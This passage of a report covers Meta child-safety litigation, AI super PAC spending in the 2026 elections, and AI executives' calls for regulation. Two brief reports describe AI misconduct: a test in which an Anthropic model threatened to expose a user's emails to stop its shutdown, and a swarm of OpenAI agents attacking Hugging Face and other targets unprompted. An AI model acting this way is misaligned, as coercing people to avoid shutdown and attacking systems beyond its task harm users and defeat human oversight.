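Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, who led the subcommittee that heard Haugen, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. The bill would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors, such as eating disorders. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, endorsed it in January 2024, although NetChoice, a trade association Snap belonged to, opposed it. Microsoft and X later endorsed it too. The Senate passed the bill that July by 91 votes to 3.

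The House never voted on the Senate bill. Some Republicans and civil liberties groups feared that its duty of care would let regulators suppress lawful speech. In December 2025 a House subcommittee approved a version that had no duty of care and would override state laws on the subject. Many supporters of the Senate bill thought this was worse than no federal law, because the states were doing more than Congress. By the end of 2025 Congress had passed neither version.

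Haugen also testified to the British and European parliaments in the autumn of 2021, when both were working on bills. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and its draft already required the largest platforms to assess the risks they create. In negotiations after her visit, lawmakers added a ban on targeting advertisements at minors by profiling them, but many members of the European Parliament had wanted limits on targeted advertising before she came forward.

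The British government announced its plans for online safety in 2019, after the father of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had killed herself, spoke out about what she had seen on Instagram. A coroner later found, based on posts that the platforms had to hand over, that online content had contributed to her death. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023. Haugen's evidence probably strengthened the case for both laws, but each place would very likely have passed a law without her.

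### The trials of 2026

American courts used insiders' evidence most directly. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about dangers to children and imposed a $375 million penalty. *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (Lee, 2026) reports that jurors heard from whistleblowers and read internal correspondence, but that the case relied on a state operation in which agents posed as children online. Béjar was one of the witnesses (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

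The next day a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, to pay $6 million to a young woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. Meta appealed in July. The woman's lawyers had shown the jury internal papers in which Zuckerberg and others discussed how to attract and keep young users, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Lawyers in such cases don't need a leak, because they can compel a company to produce its records, but a leak can help by telling them which research to ask for.

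The largest case began with Haugen's documents. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states*, trace the states' investigation to the newspaper reports of 2021. The states sued in 2023, and the trial of four states' claims opened in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Béjar testified in the first week. In the second, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Each year's payment is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion.

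Meta also agreed to give users under 18 a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta will hide the number of likes from them and stop offering them filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. A former Meta executive had told a Tennessee jury that Zuckerberg dismissed her concerns about those filters, as Law360 reported in *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*. She also said that Meta's employees generally meant well, which probably made her more believable.

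Meta wanted its competitors to face the same costs. The states will get about $5 billion of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and pay a matching sum. In 1998, the tobacco companies similarly worried that Liggett would not face the same costs as they did.

Meta's settlement with the states left open thousands of suits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). In late October, Meta settled with a teenager whose case was starting in Los Angeles (Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026)). Snap settled with two teenagers on November 2 (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026)).

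On October 21 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay an even larger penalty, $25 billion, for misleading users about privacy, The Straits Times reported in *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). The case arose from the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which the political consulting firm obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Facebook's own dissenters had little to do with the penalty, as the whistleblower, Christopher Wylie, had worked for Cambridge Analytica. Meta said it would appeal.

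| Outcome | What insiders contributed | Did it use their evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco settlement, 1998 | Liggett's papers and witnesses, stolen Brown & Williamson papers | Yes, alongside records the states compelled |
| Facebook suspends Instagram for children, 2021 | Haugen's documents | Yes |
| Competition case against Meta, lost in 2025 | Hughes's proposal, Systrom's testimony | Mostly emails the FTC compelled |
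| Senate vote on children's safety, 2024 | Haugen's documents, Béjar's testimony | Yes, but no law by the end of 2025 |
| European and British laws, 2022 and 2023 | Haugen's testimony | Partly, since both plans came first |
| New Mexico child safety verdict, 2026 | Béjar's testimony | Yes, but mainly an undercover operation |
| Los Angeles verdict, 2026 | Possibly a guide to what to ask for | Mostly records the lawyers compelled |
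| States' settlement with Meta, 2026 | Haugen's documents, Béjar's testimony | Yes, from the start of the investigation |
| New Mexico privacy order, 2026 | Nothing from Facebook's well-known dissenters | No |

Parker, Palihapitiya and McNamee don't appear in the table because no outcome clearly depended on what they said. They may have made the public more willing to believe Haugen four years later, but nobody has measured that.

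### What companies learn from leaks

Documents can only reveal harm that a company has recorded. After a leak, managers have a reason to do less research or to have lawyers control it. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, told the Senate in September 2025 that after Haugen's disclosures, Meta's lawyers began screening and sometimes blocking research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 such studies since 2022. A month later, a judge in Washington, D.C. found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to limit what they wrote about harm to teenagers, and refused to treat that advice as privileged. The Oakland judge also raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege before approving the August settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

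If companies stop writing down what they know, future whistleblowers like Haugen will have fewer documents to copy. The August settlement offers a partial substitute for leaks by giving an independent auditor wide access to Meta's information and the right to take concerns to the attorneys general, so the states won't have to wait for an employee to risk their career.

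## Withholding and redirecting political money in the AI industry

The AI industry's most public quarrels of 2026 were about investors' and executives' election spending. A former partner at Andreessen Horowitz attacked his old colleagues' spending in a newspaper, and OpenAI employees objected to their president's donations. Other critics of the industry's strategy raised tens of millions of dollars to fight it.

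### The crypto model

The AI investors borrowed their strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. Crypto companies and investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, funded a super PAC called Fairshake, which spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, according to an article that Rep. Lieu's office republished. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the method was to build a huge fund, use it to punish candidates who opposed the industry on regulation, and give money to allies in both parties.

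Fairshake's biggest target was Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. After Brown lost in 2024, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate" (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points that year, so Brown might well have lost anyway. Even so, the strategy can work if other legislators think the money might have decided the race and become more careful about crypto. In July 2025 Congress passed a law the industry had wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar.

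### Leading the Future and the patchwork

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with promises of more than $100 million, mainly from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Josh Vlasto, a Democratic operative who also advised Fairshake, helps run it. The main committee passes most of its money to other committees. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that $20 million each had gone to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. An American Mission ad called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior" and a Think Big ad praised a Utah Democrat for fighting MAGA, but neither mentioned AI.

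The group's totals depend on whether they include promises. In April 2026 it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But the main committee had reported $75.8 million in receipts to the Federal Election Commission by June 30, according to Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026). By early November, Koltai counted $125 million from Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders.

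Leading the Future wants federal preemption of state AI laws. It and its nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, ran a $10 million campaign for preemption in 2025, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Andreessen Horowitz has long warned against a "patchwork of state laws". A model reaches users in every state, and a developer can't easily train a different version for each, so the strictest state could end up setting the rules for the whole country.

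Differences in definitions, forms and deadlines would also cost companies money, even if the states all wanted the same thing. These are fixed costs, so they would burden small companies most, and each new state law would add to them.

Some of the state laws don't apply to start-ups, which weakens this argument. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes safety and reporting requirements, covers only the largest developers. Congress also hasn't passed a comprehensive AI law, so overriding the states first could leave the industry with hardly any rules. Leading the Future says it supports federal rules and opposes only those that would stifle innovation, Fearn reports. Whether preemption is a good idea depends mostly on what the federal rules would require, and the group's election ads say little about that.

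### O'Farrell's essay

On June 11, 2026, the *New York Times* published an essay by John O'Farrell, the first general partner Andreessen Horowitz hired, criticizing the firm's political spending. O'Farrell, who had also helped build three start-ups, argued that some of his friends and former partners had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to hold off a serious debate about governing AI. He traced the method to Fairshake and noted that Andreessen Horowitz had also helped fund it.

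O'Farrell thought Leading the Future existed to intimidate politicians, not to argue for a policy. He cited its campaign against Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who co-sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The group had spent $6 million on ads that hardly mentioned AI. One said Bores had made his money developing technology for US immigration enforcement, which Bores said was false. A group trying to persuade voters about AI would presumably talk about it, so O'Farrell concluded that the ads were really aimed at other legislators.

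That evidence is weaker than it looks, because super PACs usually run whatever message works best on voters, and the ads Koltai examined from the other side of the AI dispute didn't mention AI either. But Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, agrees that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians, as he told Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. He also thought Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's work on state laws and probably wouldn't exist without it. If so, the investors could say they were only answering a competitor.

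O'Farrell also objected to political spending on Anthropic's side. Public First Action, a group that Anthropic and others fund to support AI regulation, had spent more than $3 million backing Bores, about half of the total that four committees had spent to support him. O'Farrell wrote that he understood the impulse but didn't support it, because huge political spending distorts elections and wouldn't produce thoughtful policy. His objection makes it hard to dismiss him as a supporter of Anthropic.

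He conceded that bad regulation could hobble AI and that some politicians had made ill-informed attempts to regulate it. He wanted the industry to spend its money instead on things like university courses for politicians and the public, trials of AI in public services, an attempt to cure cancer, and research institutes on job losses and safety. He also disclosed that people who wanted to expose the AI lobby had approached him, and that he might give them money. He called this work public awareness, but it could easily become the kind of political spending he was criticizing.

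The essay adds little evidence about AI, since O'Farrell revealed no private discussions and relied on public figures. He also proposed no law, so the essay, like Warren Buffett's warning about derivatives, gave legislators nothing to enact. But he was partly addressing candidates, and he predicted that voters would turn against anyone who took the industry's money. A former insider can make such money less attractive without any change in the law.

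### The revolt at OpenAI

Greg and Anna Brockman promised the super PAC Leading the Future $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, and each gave $12.5 million in 2025. In February 2026 the group told the *New York Times* that the remaining $25 million would arrive in the first quarter. It had not arrived by the end of the second quarter, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reports in the *Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*.

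Some OpenAI employees saw the Brockmans' gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with Leading the Future. Brockman said in an interview the same month that he didn't agree with all of the group's spending decisions.

On June 1, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed a blog post for employees, according to internal Slack messages that Lovely obtained (*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, 2026). OpenAI published the post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the same day. It said that OpenAI had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that the company neither directed Leading the Future nor could see into its operations. It added,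 "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

The post also criticized astroturfing, which means disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X.

Some employees welcomed the post. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, pointed out that they could now show it to congressional staff. This helped because a legislator who heard from Leading the Future no longer had to assume it spoke for OpenAI.

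The separation was less complete than the post suggested. Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC. Transformer found that Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had named OpenAI as one of his four funders in a text message on May 3. Leamer later said that the "corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Leading the Future's managers. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had ever funded the network. Leamer may have been using the company's name for its president's money, which is the confusion the employees were complaining about.

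On June 11, the day O'Farrell's essay appeared, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become such a distraction. He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The shared date isn't evidence that either event caused the other. The public learned of Brockman's message on September 30.

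The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from inside and outside the company, and according to the headline of Lovely's article, employees forced Brockman to back down. Brockman's own explanation, that the donations had become a distraction for staff, supports these accounts. But a company president writing to unhappy employees has a reason to tell them that their complaints worked, so his message may overstate their influence.

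The second payment had already missed its first-quarter date before the May meeting, so Brockman may have been hesitating for other reasons, such as his disagreements with the group about spending. His representative declined to comment. The staff probably led him to decide against a payment he had been delaying, though the phrase "at this time" left him room to change his mind.

The missing second gift of $25 million would have paid for three more campaigns like the one against Bores, on which Leading the Future eventually spent $8.1 million. But the group finished the election with more than $20 million unspent, so the lack of that gift probably didn't prevent any ads it was determined to run. Donors who withhold money have more effect when the committee is short of it.

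The group's positions also changed. After employees objected to OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, the company switched its support to a stronger one. Build American AI also endorsed the stronger bill after it passed. Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against its co-sponsor. The network gave up little by endorsing these bills, since the legislatures had already voted, and it kept funding candidates who opposed strict regulation.

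### Money on the other side

Other dissenters redirected money instead of asking colleagues to withhold it. Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, founded the Guardrails Alliance, which launched on June 18 with support from technology workers, labor unions and parents. Constantin (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance* that the group had about $5 million available and hoped to raise $15 million. The group told the Federal Election Commission that it had received $741,778 by June 30, so most of the $5 million had probably been pledged but not yet paid.

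It emerged in July that seven current OpenAI employees had given the alliance more than $215,000. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of that, as well as $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores, and $28,000 directly to three candidates. He said that years of safety research could be wasted unless they led to rules for private companies. Such donations are legal, but protection against retaliation by an employer varies by state.

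The Brockmans held back more than 100 times what these seven employees gave, but the employees' jobs may have mattered more than the amount. Several of them research the risks of AI, and they were spending their own money to oppose a co-founder who was still their boss. Sneha Revanur, who founded the AI policy group Encode, saw the gifts as a sign that people with the best view of the technology were worried. She added that OpenAI's employees evidently felt able to oppose their leaders.

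Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safety rules and doesn't have to name its donors, funds one super PAC for Republicans, another for Democrats and a third for both. It said at the end of June that it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organizers attributed the surge in donations partly to a backlash against Leading the Future, which fits the finding by Baumgartner and colleagues that money on one side of an issue attracts money on the other.

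Anthropic gave the group $20 million in February, and its total had reached $40 million by November. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the first gift as help for a group that backs candidates. But according to Sledge, Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network.

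The restriction probably made little difference to the number of ads. Without Anthropic's first gift, Public First Action would still have raised about $60 million by the end of June. By November it had given its three super PACs $24.3 million, according to filings Koltai examined. Other donors' money could have covered that election spending more than twice over, with Anthropic's paying for everything else. This assumes that the $80 million wasn't mostly pledges and that few other donors set similar conditions.

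Employees also gave directly to candidates. By the end of March, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. The average was more than $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors. OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000. Federal law limits the size of these donations, but candidates decide how to spend them and pay less than super PACs for television time.

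Dissenters from the AI industry's main political strategy had substantial funding by October 2026. Rogelberg reported in June that committees favoring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on elections, compared with $22 million by committees favoring lighter regulation. The Brockmans and the venture capitalists on the lighter-regulation side had larger reserves but were not outspending their opponents. In October, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) put political giving on the safety side at about $48 million.

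Neither count covers all the industry's money. Meta has its own network and by February had committed $110 million to three committees outside California, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). One of the committees fights state AI bills.

### The Bores race

The two networks fought each other hardest in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The seat is safely Democratic, so the Democratic primary on June 23 in effect chose its next member of Congress. Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, won with 39% of the vote to about 35% for Bores. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came a distant third.

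News reports give different totals for the AI committees' spending because they appeared at different times and counted different committees. Most rely on Federal Election Commission filings, some through a tracker called Tech Influence Watch, which supplied the August figures in the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The November figures come from *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

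| Published in 2026 | Source | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 11 | O'Farrell | $6 million | $6 million, from four committees |
| June 26 | Rogelberg | $8 million | $19 million |
| July 17 | Fearn | $8.2 million | More than $19 million |
| August 16 | Arizona Capitol Times | $8 million | Nearly $19 million, from three committees |
| November 5 | Stan | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million, from Public First alone |

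The smaller committees account for most of the later differences. Dream NYC spent about $2.5 million, and You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, spent nearly $2 million, according to Bond and McDaniel. With Public First's $15 million, that makes about $19.5 million. Sledge's figure of $21.3 million for the two main networks is harder to reconcile, because it leaves only about $13 million for Public First. Either way, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, and most of their money came in the last few weeks.

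Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but the group gained little else. The winner, Lasher, had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on building data centers. On election night he told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. Vlasto said the group would keep backing candidates who want a national framework, and he didn't claim credit for beating Bores.

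In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin wants AI regulation, so this explanation suits him. A candidate who starts in single digits can also rise because voters get to know him, and $19 million in advertising would help with that. But the attacks clearly gave Bores publicity, and he said the spending had made AI a more prominent issue.

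Lasher had been the favorite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, which explains the result at least as well as the attacks do. The safety side didn't get the result it spent money for either. Kovacevich said that Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

The race is weak evidence about intimidation, because a legislator who quietly drops an AI bill leaves no record of why. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, didn't drop the subject after the White House pressed him to abandon an AI transparency bill. He criticized AI super PACs in his campaign for the state senate and won his primary on the same day that Bores lost.

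### The retreat and the November results

Both networks' candidates won most of their primaries, but this is limited evidence of the networks' success, because a committee can improve its record by backing people who are going to win anyway. In March, Leading the Future's candidates won all three Republican House primaries in which it had spent $500,000 or more, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won their primaries, and Public First's candidates had won every race except Bores's.

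According to White, Fairshake's candidates in 2026 won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its overall success rate was therefore about 91%, but its rate in the races that money might have decided was 56%.

After the primaries, the AI committees mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries and that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, and its network still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

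Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers and AI. That is plausible, since an unpopular industry's money becomes a liability. But the committees had another reason to avoid seats that could decide control of Congress. Spending heavily on such a seat makes an enemy of one party, which is a problem for a group that wants friends in both. Donations to safe incumbents cost less and offend hardly anyone.

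Leading the Future made one big exception in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost too. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that day.

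The wider totals look even worse for the technology industries, but they mostly reflect crypto spending. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted nine defeats in the first 12 competitive races to be decided, with $74.7 million spent on the losing sides. Most of that was the $64 million the crypto industry spent in Ohio trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, in a race he won. White argues that much of the influence of the industries' political committees comes from legislators' fear of them, so the defeat could matter beyond Ohio.

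The election results don't show that the committees' money hurt the candidates they backed. Pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026), and Democrats won control of Congress. A group that spends more on the losing party will back many losing candidates, whatever voters think of AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

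Events bore out O'Farrell's prediction that the industry's money would become an embarrassment more than his hope that the industry would stop spending it. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, found that Democrats had used messages about holding the industry accountable in 136 races for Congress and governor. One ad attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, for being backed by an AI super PAC. But when Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, although its importance had risen faster than that of any other issue.

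## AI company leaders who ask for binding rules

While AI super PACs fought over seats in Congress, AI company leaders were changing what they asked Congress to do. In 2024 most of the industry opposed one state's safety bill. By the end of November 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft's AI division had publicly called for limits on AI. Only Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described a law in any detail.

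### The fight over SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

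OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Sam Altman had told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, so OpenAI could argue that its position was consistent. But Congress was not close to passing a federal law, and opposing the only bill on offer made Altman's request look insincere.

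Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 in August 2024, though he said it was a tough call. His company xAI would probably have had to comply with the bill, and he had warned about AI for a decade. He was also suing OpenAI, which disliked the bill, so its objections may not have bothered him.

Anthropic offered in July to support the bill if Wiener amended it. It objected to letting the state punish companies before any harm occurred, and wanted them held liable after a disaster if their safety plans had been poor. Wiener accepted many of the changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic wasn't certain. The company influenced the text more than any other dissenter did, and made the bill milder.

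More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged California Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047. He vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, arguing that it covered only the largest models, whether or not people used them for anything risky.

### The attempt to stop the states

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei attacked the idea in the *New York Times* on June 5. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that he asked for federal disclosure rules instead. He also described a test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to expose a user's private emails unless the user called off a plan to shut it down. Companies don't usually publicize such results, and this one was more useful to legislators than another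 general warning.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Amodei's opposition was probably a minor cause. Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had objected, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, who wanted to protect Tennessee's musicians and child safety laws, abandoned a compromise at the last minute. The margin was also larger than the actual opposition, because the ban's supporters voted to remove it once they knew they had lost.

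Another attempt to ban state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, failed, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, Congress was stuck because Republicans needed seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster outside the budget process, and those senators would want real federal rules in exchange.

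### Laws that require disclosure

Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't require audits or a way to shut models down. Anthropic endorsed it on September 8, and Newsom signed it three weeks later. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December after negotiating changes that made it similar to California's law. In 2026 Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315, which Anthropic also supported.

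In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why Anthropic had asked for so little regulation. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed them. He thought disclosure would produce the evidence for better laws. He now considered the evidence sufficient, mainly because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much damage frontier models could do to computer security.

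Amodei proposed that the US government regulate powerful AI models as it does aircraft. Outside testers would check every model above a certain size for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's release. Like Winthrop Aldrich in 1933, Amodei offered text as well as an opinion, in the form of a legislative proposal that Anthropic published with his essay. By October, an "Anthropic-written safety bill" was circulating in Congress, according to a post by Trump adviser David Sacks cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

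### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They argued that AI research might soon become largely automated, that the technology could then advance beyond people's ability to control it, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

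The signers included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* cites a count by Andrew Trask, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Those shares probably understate support among researchers, since the staff totals also include salespeople and lawyers.

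The request was modest, which helps explain the number of signatures. The signers wanted governments to prepare a way of slowing down, but didn't say that anyone should slow down yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, thought they were playing down the danger. He wrote that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse wouldn't open their statement by praising its effect on commutes.

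It is also questionable whether the letter was dissent. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names, according to a count by GitHub user akrolsmir in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Economists and investors, including Vinod Khosla, whose firm backed OpenAI early, made their own public appeal that month.

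### Amodei's essays

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said companies had to slow the rate at which they made models more capable, for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

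He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments because some of this coordination might be illegal. Third, democratic governments would seek a deal with authoritarian ones, above all China.

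His second essay, on November 30, turned the plan into an outline for a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its elements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block both releases and internal training.
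- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
- A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days.
- The law would limit how fast capabilities could advance across the industry.

Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he considered infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported with approval that Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and didn't want compliance with the law to protect companies from lawsuits. His positions differ greatly from those of the investors behind Leading the Future.

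Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for a law. It would not use a new frontier model to improve its successors for 14 days after training, and it postponed training its next model from November to at least January. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work and paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. Amodei called these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

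### What the other leaders asked for

Altman agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported its direction. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a second round of statements at the end of November, which the table summarizes. In these statements, the leaders agreed more on the danger than on what to do.

| Leader | Latest public position | Would it be a binding law? |
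|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The five elements above | Yes |
| Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Shared limits on how far AI may outstrip people, with labs proving their safeguards before each step | Not necessarily |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A global pact to keep humans in control, proposed by Britain's prime minister | Possibly, if governments agree one |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | "There is no path forward without regulation" | Yes, but he gave no terms |
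| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | Support for the direction of the September essay | Unclear |

OpenAI's position has changed the most. Altman wanted licensing in 2023, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. OpenAI's November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls its ideas a starting point for shared standards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, likewise describes them as something for the labs to agree on. Brockman, who signed the statement, had given $25 million with his wife to Leading the Future. A legislator could reasonably wonder whether the statement or the donation better reflected what he wanted.

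### The White House accord

President Trump dismissed the September calls as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Two weeks later, on September 29, he and the leading labs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for all AI. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed it for recommending something like his embedded evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

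The accord is the closest the September campaign has come to a result. It came 17 days after Amodei's essay and may owe something to him, although the Hugging Face attack had already led Senator Josh Hawley to open an investigation. The accord may also have made a law less likely by letting the administration say it had dealt with the problem.

Congress hasn't passed any law on frontier AI safety since the July letter. VandeHei and Allen wrote of "no new laws, no real enforcement" eleven weeks after the first essay. The existing laws in California and New York date from 2025, when the industry was still divided and Anthropic was asking only for disclosure.

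### Sacks on fixed costs

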